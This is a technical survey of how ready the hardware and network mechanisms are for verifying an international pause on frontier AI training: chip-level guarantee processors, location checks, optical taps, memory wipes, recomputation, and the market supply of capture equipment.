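Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a proposal to attach a complete monitoring system to each accelerator. Petrie and Aarne wrote their study of it for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. In the proposed system, a small computer called a guarantee processor checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the processor and accelerator from tampering.

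The guarantee processor collects data from the accelerator, such as the contents of its memory, the instructions it receives or its network traffic. It checks the data locally and signs a certificate stating that the work complied with the rules. The owner can show the certificate to a verifier without revealing the model. To apply a limit on the total computation in a training run, the guarantee processors on many accelerators would exchange encrypted messages and add up their counts. The parties can change the rules later only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance approve.

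Because a verifier might not trust the accelerator to report its own activity, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock" design, in which everything that enters or leaves the accelerator must pass through the guarantee processor. Much of this traffic already passes through the network interface controller, which makes it a natural place for the processor. The processor could also repeat a small part of the accelerator's work. A Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so rechecking the work of one would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

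The enclosure can be simpler if it is used only for verification. A tamper-evident casing is enough when inspectors visit and can respond to a violation afterwards. If the agreement also has to prevent future misuse, the enclosure must disable the accelerator as soon as someone breaks in, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be slower and harder to build. A training pause with regular inspections could start with the tamper-evident version.

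Neither side should have to trust the guarantee processor without checking it. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to run the same checks on three processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result, which resembles Cankaya's use of three recomputation clusters. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level political support.

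The study set a target of large-scale deployment by 2027, because data centres built between 2025 and 2030 may still be used for later generations of AI. A version built into new chips will miss that date because a new die takes too long to produce. A version that plugs into existing servers is more likely to be ready soon, but it would be easier to detach from the accelerator and would need a larger enclosure around it.

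### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, sorts 20 governance mechanisms into four classes of technical feasibility. Some mechanisms appear in more than one class because they have both an easy version and a much harder one.

| Class | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Functional prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection; power monitoring for coarse detection |
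| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks in software; attestation with existing commercial features |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip; FlexHEG; attestation that withstands a hostile state |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear route to a product | Limits on networking built into chips; training runs that need several governments' cryptographic approval |

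The rating can depend heavily on the opponent. For example, cloud companies already sell attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, to customers who want to protect their data from other tenants. But Ansari puts attestation in the research class when the opponent is a government with physical possession of the chips and a specialised laboratory.

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. The maturity ratings are based on published work and use the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed, so a private project could be further ahead. The ratings also apply to complete systems, and the FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention, which measures power, is only one part of the design.

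### Six to ten years for silicon that rivals can trust

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, gives the longest estimate, a development cycle of six to ten years for verification-grade custom silicon, meaning chips trustworthy enough for an international agreement. The cycle includes specification, tape-out, formal verification of the circuit design, manufacturing, certification, and deployment across whole clusters. They argue that an open design that no single company controls would take longer, because governments would have to agree on the hardware itself.

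Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have a reason to stress the delays, because their figure for custom silicon makes their own alternative look fast. That alternative combines cryptographic proofs with network taps, and they expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months.

Other estimates are somewhat shorter but of the same order. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the changes to all leading accelerator designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace the older generation in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for deployment, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Aarne co-wrote both estimates, so they are less independent than they seem.

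In all three cases, much of the time comes after the engineers finish the design, which matters when comparing them with reports of very fast chip projects.

### Jalapeño as a test case

OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom took more than 18 months to develop Jalapeño, an inference accelerator. The 18-month figure, which would make six to ten years look far too cautious, seems to come from a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in October 2025. He said that work with Broadcom had begun about 18 months earlier, The Independent reported. The first chips did not come back from the factory until the following May.

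OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) gave an even shorter official figure in June, announcing that they had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, possibly the fastest such cycle ever for a high-performance chip. Later accounts show that this figure leaves out the earliest work. Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, which includes an interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, counts the nine months from the first register-transfer level (RTL) code, which engineers write to describe the circuits in detail after choosing the chip's overall architecture.

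| Period | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL code to tape-out | 9 months | Tom's Hardware |
| First hiring, in mid-2024, to tape-out | About 16 months | Shan and colleagues |
| Initial architecture to first chip | Under 20 months | Infobae |
| Mid-2024 to planned first deployment, at the end of 2026 | About 30 months | Calculated from the dates |

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the 16-month figure. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) gives the figure of under 20 months. In late August, OpenAI still planned to deploy the chip by the end of the year, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'* (2026).

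The time from the first hiring to the first deployment of Jalapeño therefore supports the estimate that changing the die takes more than two years. An established company would not need to hire a team from scratch, but it would have to fit the monitoring into a design with its own schedule and customers.

Jalapeño suggests that the design stage is getting shorter. OpenAI used its own AI models to help write and test the design, and Infobae reports that the team averaged fewer than 100 people. Ho told Tom's Hardware that comparable work used to take 18 months to two years, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts the normal time from concept to tape-out at two to three years. On Ho's figures, the saving is 9 to 15 months. The same saving would shorten a verification chip's timeline from six to ten years to roughly five to nine.

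### Why certification takes extra time

OpenAI could find out whether Jalapeño worked by running models on it. A certifier of a monitoring chip has to establish that it does only what its design describes, and ordinary use cannot show this because a hidden function might respond only to one rare input. Examiners therefore have to study the design, prove mathematically that the circuits follow the specification, and check that the manufactured chips match it. They also have to attack finished chips, which cannot begin until the factory has made some.

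Each flaw that examiners find may require another round of manufacturing. Even without a hostile examiner, OpenAI made a second version of Jalapeño's silicon, which reportedly improved performance per watt by up to 25%. A certified chip would need to be at least partly re-examined after a change like this. AI tools could speed up some of the checking, but rival governments would still have to agree on the tests and have their own experts repeat them.

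Ansari argues that a state is unlikely to alter thousands of chips one at a time, because each would require slow laboratory work. The greater danger is a change to the design or manufacturing process that affects every chip in a production run. Certifying the published design would not reveal such a change unless inspectors also compared samples from the factory with that design.

The nearest existing model is FIPS 140-3, an American standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the highest rating under the FIPS 140 process, all from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although researchers broke an older IBM device. How well the four would resist an attack by a state is unknown. Accelerators are larger than these devices and give off far more heat, so engineers would have to adapt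 the enclosures before testing them.

A small, separate guarantee processor would be easier to certify than an entire accelerator, because examiners could concentrate on a simple chip and the connection that supplies its data. This is a good reason to put the first trusted monitoring circuits on a board or plug-in card, even though the die offers better access.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

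Location checks are the closest of these mechanisms to general use, because of American concern about chips smuggled to China. In the strongest version, a server at a known place sends the accelerator a random number, and the accelerator signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, and a slow connection can only make it seem further away than it is.

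Using several servers in different places can narrow down where a chip is. Ansari cites an analysis by Brass and Aarne, who expect a few dozen servers to be enough and to cost less than $1 million over several years. The method identifies a country or region more easily than a particular building, and it depends on the secret key staying inside the chip.

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of tracking for advanced AI chips exported from the United States. It was not yet law in early December 2026, but Eastland reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

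Descriptions of the Chip Security Act differ on whether chips must report their location. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a House committee's summary that presents location verification as a requirement. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, by 42 votes to 0, does not force companies to install tracking technology or remote shut-off.

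The bill's wording supports the looser reading. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic inspections. The Commerce Department would choose among these and would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which gives owners time to prepare. The text also limits the department to techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect. This favours existing software and gives chip makers little reason to design new silicon. Eastland reports that the bill changed very little after March.

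Industry resistance has weakened. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's later actions fit his account. Eastland reports that it will require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for American government audits.

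These measures would help a pause only modestly. They apply only to chips outside the United States, which holds most of the world's AI compute. They also show where a chip is, but not whether it is training a model. They would mainly give inspectors a list to compare with the chips they count on site.

### What could arrive in the first year of a pause

Firmware logs and software location checks could reach data centres within the first year, if the chip designers cooperate. A verifier that does not trust the designers should treat the logs as part of the prover's declaration and check them against network taps and recomputation. The logs would still be useful, because a prover that falsified them would have to keep them consistent with everything else the verifier measured.

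Some board-level monitoring could also arrive in the first year if accelerator production continued. If every maker needed four months to add a monitoring chip and world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, about 55% of capacity would carry the chip by the end of the year. With an eight-month delay, the share would be about 33%. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that all makers switch on the same day and that someone has a tested design ready. If the pause stopped production, installers could only add parts that plug into existing servers, one server at a time.

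On-die monitoring could contribute only to a long pause. The first chips might appear in the third year, but chips certified by both sides would probably come several years later. A pause could also slow the changeover to new hardware. Petrie and Aarne treat old accelerators as displaced once they are no longer useful for frontier development, which happens because training runs keep growing. If frontier training stopped, the best existing models would stay the benchmark, and the accelerators that trained them could still train something slightly better years later. Inspectors would have to keep monitoring those accelerators, or confirm that their owners had destroyed them, even after trustworthy new chips became available.

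## Laboratory tests of monitoring equipment

Engineers have begun to test parts of the retrofit equipment, usually one component at a time and without anyone trying to defeat it. The performance each part needs depends on how a prover might cheat. For example, reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so a prover could generate training data on monitored machines that should be serving customers, then use it to train a model at a hidden site.

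An informal analysis of inference monitoring estimates what it would take to slow such training substantially with present algorithms. Any one of three performance levels would be enough:

- The verifier accounts for more than 95% of the computation on the monitored machines.
- The prover wipes the machines' memory every few minutes, and the verifier confirms each wipe.
- Undeclared data make up less than 0.01% of the machines' output.

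The 95% level is based on the assumption that a state might already have about 5% of its accelerators at hidden sites, so misusing a similar share at monitored sites would add little. The 0.01% level is based on how much of the generated material a developer can lose and still train effectively. In one published experiment, reinforcement learning began to work less well when the developer kept only one example in 16. A 0.01% limit would let through one in 10,000.

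Frequent wipes would stop the prover from keeping an updated model on the monitored machines. How often they are needed depends on how fast the prover can load a new model. A 3-gigabyte model takes more than eight hours to load if the data rate is limited to 100 kilobytes a second, but five minutes if the limit is 10 megabytes a second. Informal estimates of the data rate a rack needs for text inference differ so much that either limit is plausible.

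When the analysis first appeared, the author knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels. The author later added that memory checks and recomputation were probably workable, and that engineers would probably build some prototypes within months. As of early December 2026, no published result appears to reach any of the three levels.

### Splitting light on fast links

Companies already sell passive taps, which use a splitter to divert some of the light in a fibre. NEOX Networks' *PacketRaven Network TAP* works on links of up to 400 gigabits a second, according to the manufacturer, and comes with splits from 50:50 to 90:10.

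Engineers measure the lost light in decibels (dB). If a fraction p of the light continues along a path, the loss on that path is −10 log₁₀ p dB. A 50:50 splitter causes a loss of 3 dB on the working link. A 90:10 splitter causes a loss of only about 0.5 dB there, but the tap receives a tenth of the light, a loss of 10 dB. Each link can tolerate only a certain total loss before its receiver makes too many errors, and the fibre and connectors already cause some of that loss.

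Current AI networks signal so fast that they can tolerate little loss of light. Their lasers change brightness 53 to 112 billion times a second (53 to 112 gigabaud), and each pulse has one of four brightness levels, which lets it carry two bits. The levels are close together, so dimming the light causes errors sooner than it would with on-off pulses. A tap's overall speed rating is not enough to show whether it will work on a given link, because a 400-gigabit link may use four lanes at about 53 gigabaud or eight at half that rate.

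Amodo has compared the link budgets, reliability and latency of tap technologies for AI networks. But Cankaya describes passive splitting at 53 to 112 gigabaud under realistic conditions as an open question that Amodo is still investigating. In the earlier tap study, Cankaya also left open whether the diverted light would need an amplifier and how a tap should handle data spread over several lanes.

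A negative answer would mainly affect backend taps. On frontend links, operators could use active taps, which receive the signal and resend it at full strength. For copper cables, Cankaya suggests adapting retimers, chips that restore a weakened signal partway along a cable. Current retimers delay the signal by about 60 nanoseconds and have no outlet for a copy of the data, so their makers would have to add one.

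### Hashing, cleaning and limiting traffic

An FPGA can hash the traffic on a fast link by running many small circuits in parallel. The common 256-bit version of SHA-3, a standard hash function, processes 1,088 bits at a time in 24 rounds. A circuit that completed one round per clock tick at an assumed speed of 400 megahertz would hash about 18 gigabits per second. About two dozen such circuits could keep up with a 400-gigabit-per-second link, provided each worked on a different group of packets.

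Cankaya considers the research on such circuits mostly finished, citing published work on fast SHA-3 hashing, but knows of no commercial product. Stock exchanges already use FPGA taps to read and timestamp traffic, and Cankaya estimates that this technology can reach 800 gigabits a second or more. Engineers still have to combine these functions in one device and test it at full speed with real data-centre traffic.

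The main precedent for removing hidden messages from network traffic is NetWarden, which researchers at Rice University presented in 2020. They reprogrammed a commercial network switch to clean up packet headers and timing, and claimed it was the first practical high-speed device of its kind. The switch protected its owner, so the researchers did not have to satisfy two rivals who each distrusted it. The Secure Gateway Device is meant to satisfy both rivals, but it is still only a design.

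A simpler device would limit how much data a group of accelerators can exchange with the outside. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a MIRI study, tested this idea on AI accelerators and concluded that bandwidth limits affect training and inference differently enough to separate them. It also cites a 2026 prototype from Amodo that uses programmable network cards to limit the traffic of a single server tray.

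It is less clear how much a bandwidth limit would slow a determined developer, because some training methods need little communication. Researchers used one of them to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on about 20 groups of machines that exchanged heavily compressed updates every 30 steps. Scaling those figures to a trillion-parameter model suggests that a limit of 10 megabytes a second per rack would slow training roughly tenfold. Frontier training would need thousands of groups, and nobody has shown that the method still works well with that many.

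### How memory challenges and wipes work

In a memory challenge, the verifier sets a deadline too short for the machine to fetch the requested data from elsewhere or recalculate it. Cankaya gives about 100 nanoseconds for a read from ordinary memory and about 3,000 for a read from one of the fastest drives. Reading another server's memory over a fast network takes roughly 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. A well-placed probe might detect differences this small, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can tell one server's memory from another's.

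In a memory wipe, the prover fills the whole memory with incompressible, random-looking data, and the verifier then runs the same test across all of it. If 0.01% of the locations held something else, about 30,000 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. At one check per millisecond, that would take 30 seconds.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports the firm's first experiments. Sending the filler data over the network would be slow, since a rack may hold 500 terabytes and a 400-gigabit link would need two to three hours to deliver them. Amodo Design instead has each machine generate the data from a short number supplied by the verifier. But a machine that can generate the data could also delete them and recalculate each piece on request. To prevent this, the method makes each piece, called a label, depend on earlier labels:

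L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

H is a hash function, n is the label's position, p₁ to pₖ are the positions of the earlier labels used to compute it, and ‖ means joining data end to end. A prover who deletes a label has to recalculate many others to recover it. The wipe is secure if q < γ, where q is the number of hashes the prover can compute before the deadline and γ is the smallest number needed to recover a missing label.

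### Why a wipe takes minutes or hours

Amodo Design first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer. The program overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the computer's 2 gigabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. The operating system needs some of the memory, and early versions of the program crashed the machine by overwriting that part.

The next tests used a server with Nvidia H200 accelerators and a 32-core processor. In the simplest version of the method, most labels are too easy to recalculate, so the machine computes about 2,084 for each one it keeps. The processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, so filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) would take 61 hours.

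Amodo Design shortened this by dividing the memory into small chunks, each with its own set of labels. Smaller sets need fewer discarded labels, and the processor can fill many chunks at once. A cheating processor could compute about 40,900 hashes within a one-millisecond deadline, so the firm set γ at 65,536. It estimates from the measured speeds that wiping the volatile memory (memory that loses its contents without power) of one GB200 server tray would take about 43 minutes. The GB200 is a newer Nvidia system than the H200. Hashing takes most of that time. A whole pod should take about as long if all its servers work at the same time.

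Drives take hours to fill because they cannot sustain their advertised speed. The 1-terabyte drive in the test was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes. It averaged 160 mebibytes (about 168 megabytes) a second and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. This estimate is probably too high for a data centre, since newer drives should sustain higher speeds. If the storage were split across eight similar drives writing at once, filling it would take about three hours. Operators could also avoid the delay by keeping drives out of the monitored racks.

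The security margin is thin, because hardware that hashed 1.6 times as fast could recover a missing label in time. Amodo Design regards one millisecond as a generous deadline, so a verifier could probably shorten it. But even a much shorter deadline might leave enough time to fetch data from another server. The prover would therefore have to wipe all connected machines together or disconnect them first, but the tests covered only single machines. Amodo Design also corrected its original results, which left out part of the security requirement, so another team should check the new ones.

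A 43-minute wipe is far too slow to repeat every few minutes. Wiping every eight hours would take up about 9% of a machine's time. That might be frequent enough if the verifier could limit traffic to 100 kilobytes a second and the prover could not work with models much smaller than 3 gigabytes. Some memory would remain unwiped, and Amodo Design hopes to keep this below one gibibyte. If that much remained in each eight-accelerator server, a 256-accelerator pod would retain up to 32 gibibytes, enough for about 11 3-gigabyte models split across its servers. Network switches also contain memory, and the firm has yet to work out how to wipe it.

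### Rerunning work on different hardware

Even an honest rerun can give a different result if the machine adds the same numbers in a different order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds away each 4 and gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. In accelerators, the order can change with the type of chip, the software and the number of requests they process together.

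Some methods allow small differences and test whether rounding could explain them. In DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, the verifier repeats the random choices used to select each token, so an honest rerun should rarely produce a different token. Cankaya reports that DiFR is efficient and can detect when an operator has substituted a less precise version of the model. However, according to the informal analysis, an estimated 1% of the output in current prototypes could come from a different model without raising suspicion, which is 100 times the 0.01% level.

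Other researchers have tried to make the results identical. Verde, a system from 2025, fixes the order of the additions and uses 32-bit numbers, and it gave identical language-model outputs on several kinds of Nvidia GPU. Commercial services usually use less precise numbers because they are faster, so copying Verde exactly would slow them down. Fixing the order alone may cause a much smaller slowdown, which Thinking Machines, an AI company, reportedly measured at about 5%.

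Cankaya's own method, published in 2026, leaves most of the work to the verifier. The prover records the chip type, model weights, software versions, division of work between chips, and number of requests in each batch. Only the last of these changes from batch to batch, so the record stays small. A program on different hardware then reproduces the original chip's order of addition. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reruns of Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

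Cankaya's result is the closest to the 0.01% level, because requiring an exact match prevents a prover from hiding data in rounding errors. But frontier models are far larger than the one in the demonstration, commercial services use more specialised software, and Cankaya has not yet made the program fast. A prover could also hide data in packet headers or timing. Cankaya mentions unpublished work in which several machines produced identical network packets on each run, which would help prevent a prover from hiding data in the headers.

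Zero-knowledge proofs are further from practical use. ZKML, an early system, took about an hour on 128 processor cores with a terabyte of memory to prove that a model with 81 million parameters had done one calculation correctly.

### Accounting for spare capacity

The 95% level concerns the capacity that declared work leaves free, and few groups have published tests of ways to account for that capacity. Cankaya describes one project, unpublished at the time, that fills all free memory with the verifier's data and checks the data at random locations, which leaves little memory for undeclared work.

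Cankaya also cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, in which a language model uses readings of a machine's power use, activity, memory use, clock speed and temperature to judge whether the machine was training and how large its model was. Some of the readings normally come from the accelerator itself, so a prover might be able to falsify them. Classifying a workload correctly is also easier than showing that no more than 5% of the computation is missing from the prover's declaration.

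### Pilots under way

Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team has authority over Lucid's test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones, which should make Lucid's findings more credible than a company's tests of its own product. But the companies' joint account of the two projects gives no results, so neither is yet evidence that the equipment works.

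The open-source project *Fides* lists grades that Amodo gave to 17 strands of work needed for taps and recomputation. Four were active, six had not started, seven were not on track and one, memory wipes, was marked as uncertain. These add up to 18, not 17, so at least one figure is wrong, but they suggest that most of the work had not started or was not on track.

*Fides* is a software simulation of a tap that commits to a record of a machine's activity and later reveals random samples of it. In its main example, a machine hides one training step in each period of inference. The samples have about a 46% chance of exposing that step in any one period and more than a 99.7% chance of exposing at least one over ten periods. The activity records are artificial, so the simulation tests the cryptography and the arithmetic but none of the hardware.

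### From one bench to thousands of units

A short test of a few devices gives little information about how often they fail. If a group of devices runs for a total of T years without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/T per device per year. Ten taps running for three months add up to 2.5 device-years, so even if none fails, the rate could still be as high as 1.2 failures per device per year. At a site with 9,400 hashing devices, as in the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators, that rate would mean about 11,000 failures a year.

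Even reliable equipment would fail regularly at this scale. If each hashing device failed once in 50 years on average, the site would have about 190 failures a year, or one every two days. A fleet of 10 million accelerators would have about 50 failures a day. With three devices at each tap point, the other two could keep recording while someone replaced the third. A faulty software update or a power cut could disable all three, and the verifier would have to decide whether the gap in the record was an accident. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was no higher than one in 50 years, a trial would need to run 600 devices for three months without a failure.

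False alarms present a similar problem. If 300 honest reruns all match in the laboratory, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 1%. An audit of 3,000 honest reruns could then produce 30 false accusations.

Laboratory staff also work with clean connectors, a few known types of transceiver and equipment they installed themselves. In a working data centre, contractors would fit thousands of taps to links of different ages and makes, some of which have less spare optical power than the laboratory link. Cankaya still lists secure installation and the taps' power supply as open questions.

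### Readiness in December 2026

| Component | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Passive optical taps | Sold commercially for links of up to 400 gigabits a second | Link budgets at the signalling rates of AI networks |
| FPGA taps that read and timestamp traffic | Sold commercially | Hashing and protection against a hostile state |
| Fast hashing circuits | Shown in a laboratory | A complete tap running at full speed |
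| Traffic cleaning on a programmable switch | Shown in a laboratory | A version that two rivals can trust |
| Secure Gateway Device | Only designed | Working hardware |
| Bandwidth limiter for a server tray | Shown in a laboratory | Effect on low-communication training at frontier scale |
| Wiping of volatile memory | Shown in a laboratory on single machines | Speed, unwiped remainder and simultaneous wiping of a pod |
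| Wiping of drives | Shown in a laboratory on individual drives | Sustained writing speed |
| Network probe that tells servers' memories apart | Only designed | A first demonstration |
| Recomputation that tolerates rounding differences | Shown in a laboratory | About 1% of output left unexplained |
| Exact recomputation | Shown in a laboratory on a small model | Speed, and tests on frontier models |
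| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Shown in a laboratory | Cost, and exact treatment of rounding |
| Isolated room with three recomputation clusters | Only designed | Construction and attack by a red team |
| Enclosures and jammers around server racks | Only designed as a complete system | Power filters suited to mass production |

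## Market evidence on taps, meters, cameras and seals

Companies already sell taps, power meters, cameras and seals, so a verifier could begin with commercial products. The meter, camera and seal industries are far larger than a pause would need. The traffic-capture industry is much smaller, and Cankaya knows of no device on sale that hashes all the traffic on a link. Makers rarely publish unit sales or delivery times, so estimates of yearly output have to start from revenue, prices and known installations.

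### Makers and prices of capture equipment

A passive tap diverts light to a capture device, which timestamps the traffic and stores or forwards it. Large networks often add a packet broker, which gathers traffic from many taps, filters it and passes it to analysis software.

Arista, Keysight and Gigamon are American companies. Endace, which makes devices that record all the traffic on a network for later investigation, is from New Zealand. MarketPublishers' *Global Network Packet Broker Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) lists 17 suppliers of packet brokers, including a few European firms such as Cubro of Austria, but apparently no Chinese ones. The equipment may be made elsewhere, since network companies often hire contract manufacturers in Asia.

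Revenue gives a rough idea of volume. Gigamon (2026) reports estimates by the research firm 650 Group for "deep observability", a market that covers probes, software agents, and products that filter or decrypt copied traffic. 650 Group estimates that Gigamon had 51% of this market in 2025. It expects the market to grow by 29% a year to nearly $2.1 billion in 2030, which implies sales of about $590 million in 2025 (2.1 ÷ 1.29⁵).

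Cankaya puts the hardware for a tap that reads and hashes packets at under $10,000 a unit. If customers had spent the whole $590 million on devices at $10,000 each, they would have bought about 59,000. The true number could be lower, because much of the revenue comes from software, or higher, because many devices cost less. At 59,000 a year, making the 940,000 hashing devices in the earlier example of 10 million accelerators would take about 16 years. Merging each pod's links would reduce the number needed to about 117,000, which would take about two years.

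Public prices are often old or missing. In December 2021, Gigamon (2021) listed a module with four taps for 10-gigabit links at $19,995, or about $5,000 per tap, and a version certified for telephone exchanges at $3,000 more. CDW gives a price only on request for a passive tap that handles up to 100 gigabits a second (*Gigamon G-TAP M Series TAP-M263LT*). The 2021 price per tap is below the $12,800 per tap point that the 1% cost ceiling allows, but it buys a single slow tap without hashing, and the worked example puts three hashing devices at each point.

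HigherGov's *Gigamon Network Tap Components* records a contract worth up to $30.8 million with the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs American military networks. The contract runs from May 2023 to May 2027. The parts for 9,400 hashing devices at one site with 100,000 accelerators would cost about $55 million, well above the contract's maximum value.

American agencies also already have contracts that could speed up an order. Carahsoft's *Gigamon Government Procurement Contracts* lists several that let agencies buy Gigamon's products, including one that runs until August 2028. These contracts would save paperwork but would not increase factory capacity.

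### A stock exchange and American carriers

Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, uses capture devices to establish the exact order in which trading messages arrive. It installed 60 Arista devices in its Frankfurt data centre over six months. They monitor lines that carry 10 gigabits a second, timestamp traffic to within a nanosecond, and have enough buffer memory to avoid losing data during bursts. A-Team Insight reports that the devices began operating in the summer of 2017. In a presentation, Deutsche Börse (2018) counted more than 260 individually monitored order lines and more than 500 capture ports.

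Metamako, which Arista later bought, supplied the sixty devices. Its chief executive, Kevin Covington, described the order as one of the company's largest up to then, according to Markets Media.

The second precedent is lawful interception, in which a telephone or internet company copies a customer's traffic after a court order. Cankaya reports that roughly 100 American service providers use a probe made by Subsentio, but the number of devices could be different. For example, Subsentio (2015) described a service, then being tested across 20 states, in which many carriers could share a single probe. Some suppliers don't install equipment permanently, and ZCorum's *CALEA Solution* offers to ship a probe once a provider receives a legal order.

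| Deployment or requirement | Monitored points | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Börse, Frankfurt | More than 260 order lines | 60 |
| Subsentio's interception probe | Unpublished | Unpublished, at about 100 providers |
| Pause, one site with 100,000 accelerators | About 3,130 | 9,400, or 1,170 with merged links |
| Pause, 10 million accelerators | About 313,000 | 940,000, or 117,000 with merged links |

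One large AI site would therefore have about 12 times as many tap points as Deutsche Börse has monitored order lines. Even with merged links, it would need almost 20 times as many devices as the exchange. The exchange installed its devices during a wider network redesign, so its six-month schedule is a poor guide to how fast installers could work in an emergency.

Deutsche Börse is good evidence that capture hardware can keep a complete record of busy links for years. The interception probes show that an outside company can run standard equipment inside many firms' networks. But the probes look for named targets' traffic, while a verifier's tap has to record everything. Both precedents also rely on a supplier that the network's owner trusts.

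### From commercial product to verification device

The most basic change is to hash all the traffic. Some products already calculate hashes for other purposes. Telesoft's *Alert Probe* handles 400 gigabits a second and hashes the packets that open an encrypted connection, which helps security staff recognise the software at the other end. These hashes do not commit anyone to the data that follow.

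Arista's platform may be an easier starting point because its FPGA can run different applications. Arista offers several for trading networks, along with tools for outside developers. A team could write a hashing application and test it on existing devices, and a first demonstration might take a small team a few months. But anyone who could load a new application could also remove the hashing, so the final version would need a fixed configuration that both sides had checked.

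Commercial devices also contain far more software than a verifier would want. The probe that Subsentio (2016) introduced for smaller carriers lets its owner configure and manage it remotely, which gives an attacker a way in. Gigamon now sells an AI application that analyses network data and tools that identify traffic from more than 40 AI services. A verifier's tap must not interpret the content, so makers would have to remove many of the features that other customers pay for.

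Device failure is another problem. Companies sell bypass units that keep traffic flowing around broken monitoring equipment, and Gigamon's 2021 list had one for two 10-gigabit links at $24,965. Operators have a strong reason to want them. Cankaya estimates that a 256-accelerator pod could earn about $100,000 a day from inference, and it would lose all of that income while its only connection was down. But the verifier would have no record of traffic sent during a bypass. A pod could instead have spare taps, so that it would lose its connection only if all of them failed.

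Devices from three brands may not be independent, because they could contain chips from the same supplier. The Arista devices in Frankfurt use an FPGA from Xilinx, now part of AMD, and Cankaya also chose a Xilinx FPGA for the cost estimate. A verifier would have to trace suppliers down to the chip. China would probably want at least one Chinese device at each tap point, and a company that makes network switches might be able to develop one.

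Inspectors also need access that customers rarely get. They would have to compare the circuits with an agreed design and take randomly chosen devices to a laboratory for tests that might destroy them. Makers would need to release design files and supply spares. Cankaya suggests that operators be able to swap the optical components without shutting down the system, so inspectors can remove any of them at short notice.

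Some commercial products already meet part of these requirements. NEOX Networks' *NEOXPacketRaven Multimode Fiber Network TAPs* (2026) describes passive taps that act as data diodes, so monitoring equipment cannot send signals back into the network. The German company Infodas makes a network card for classified networks, and the card's FPGA receives its final configuration in a secure facility after manufacture. Germany, the EU and NATO have approved the card for information classified as secret, but they are allies, and China would give their approval little weight.

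Subsentio's smaller probe follows an industry standard, and under American interception law, a carrier that uses equipment built to this standard is presumed to comply. The parties to a pause could organise the market in a similar way by publishing a specification for taps. Any company could then build a device, and each side could test it before adding it to an approved list.

### Splitters and the light they need

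Passive taps are compact and widely available. Profitap's *High Density Modular TAP* fits up to 24 modules into one rack unit (about 4.4 centimetres high). At that density, the splitters for all 3,130 tap points at the example site would fill about three racks. American cabling companies such as Corning and CommScope sell tap modules or publish guidance on fitting them.

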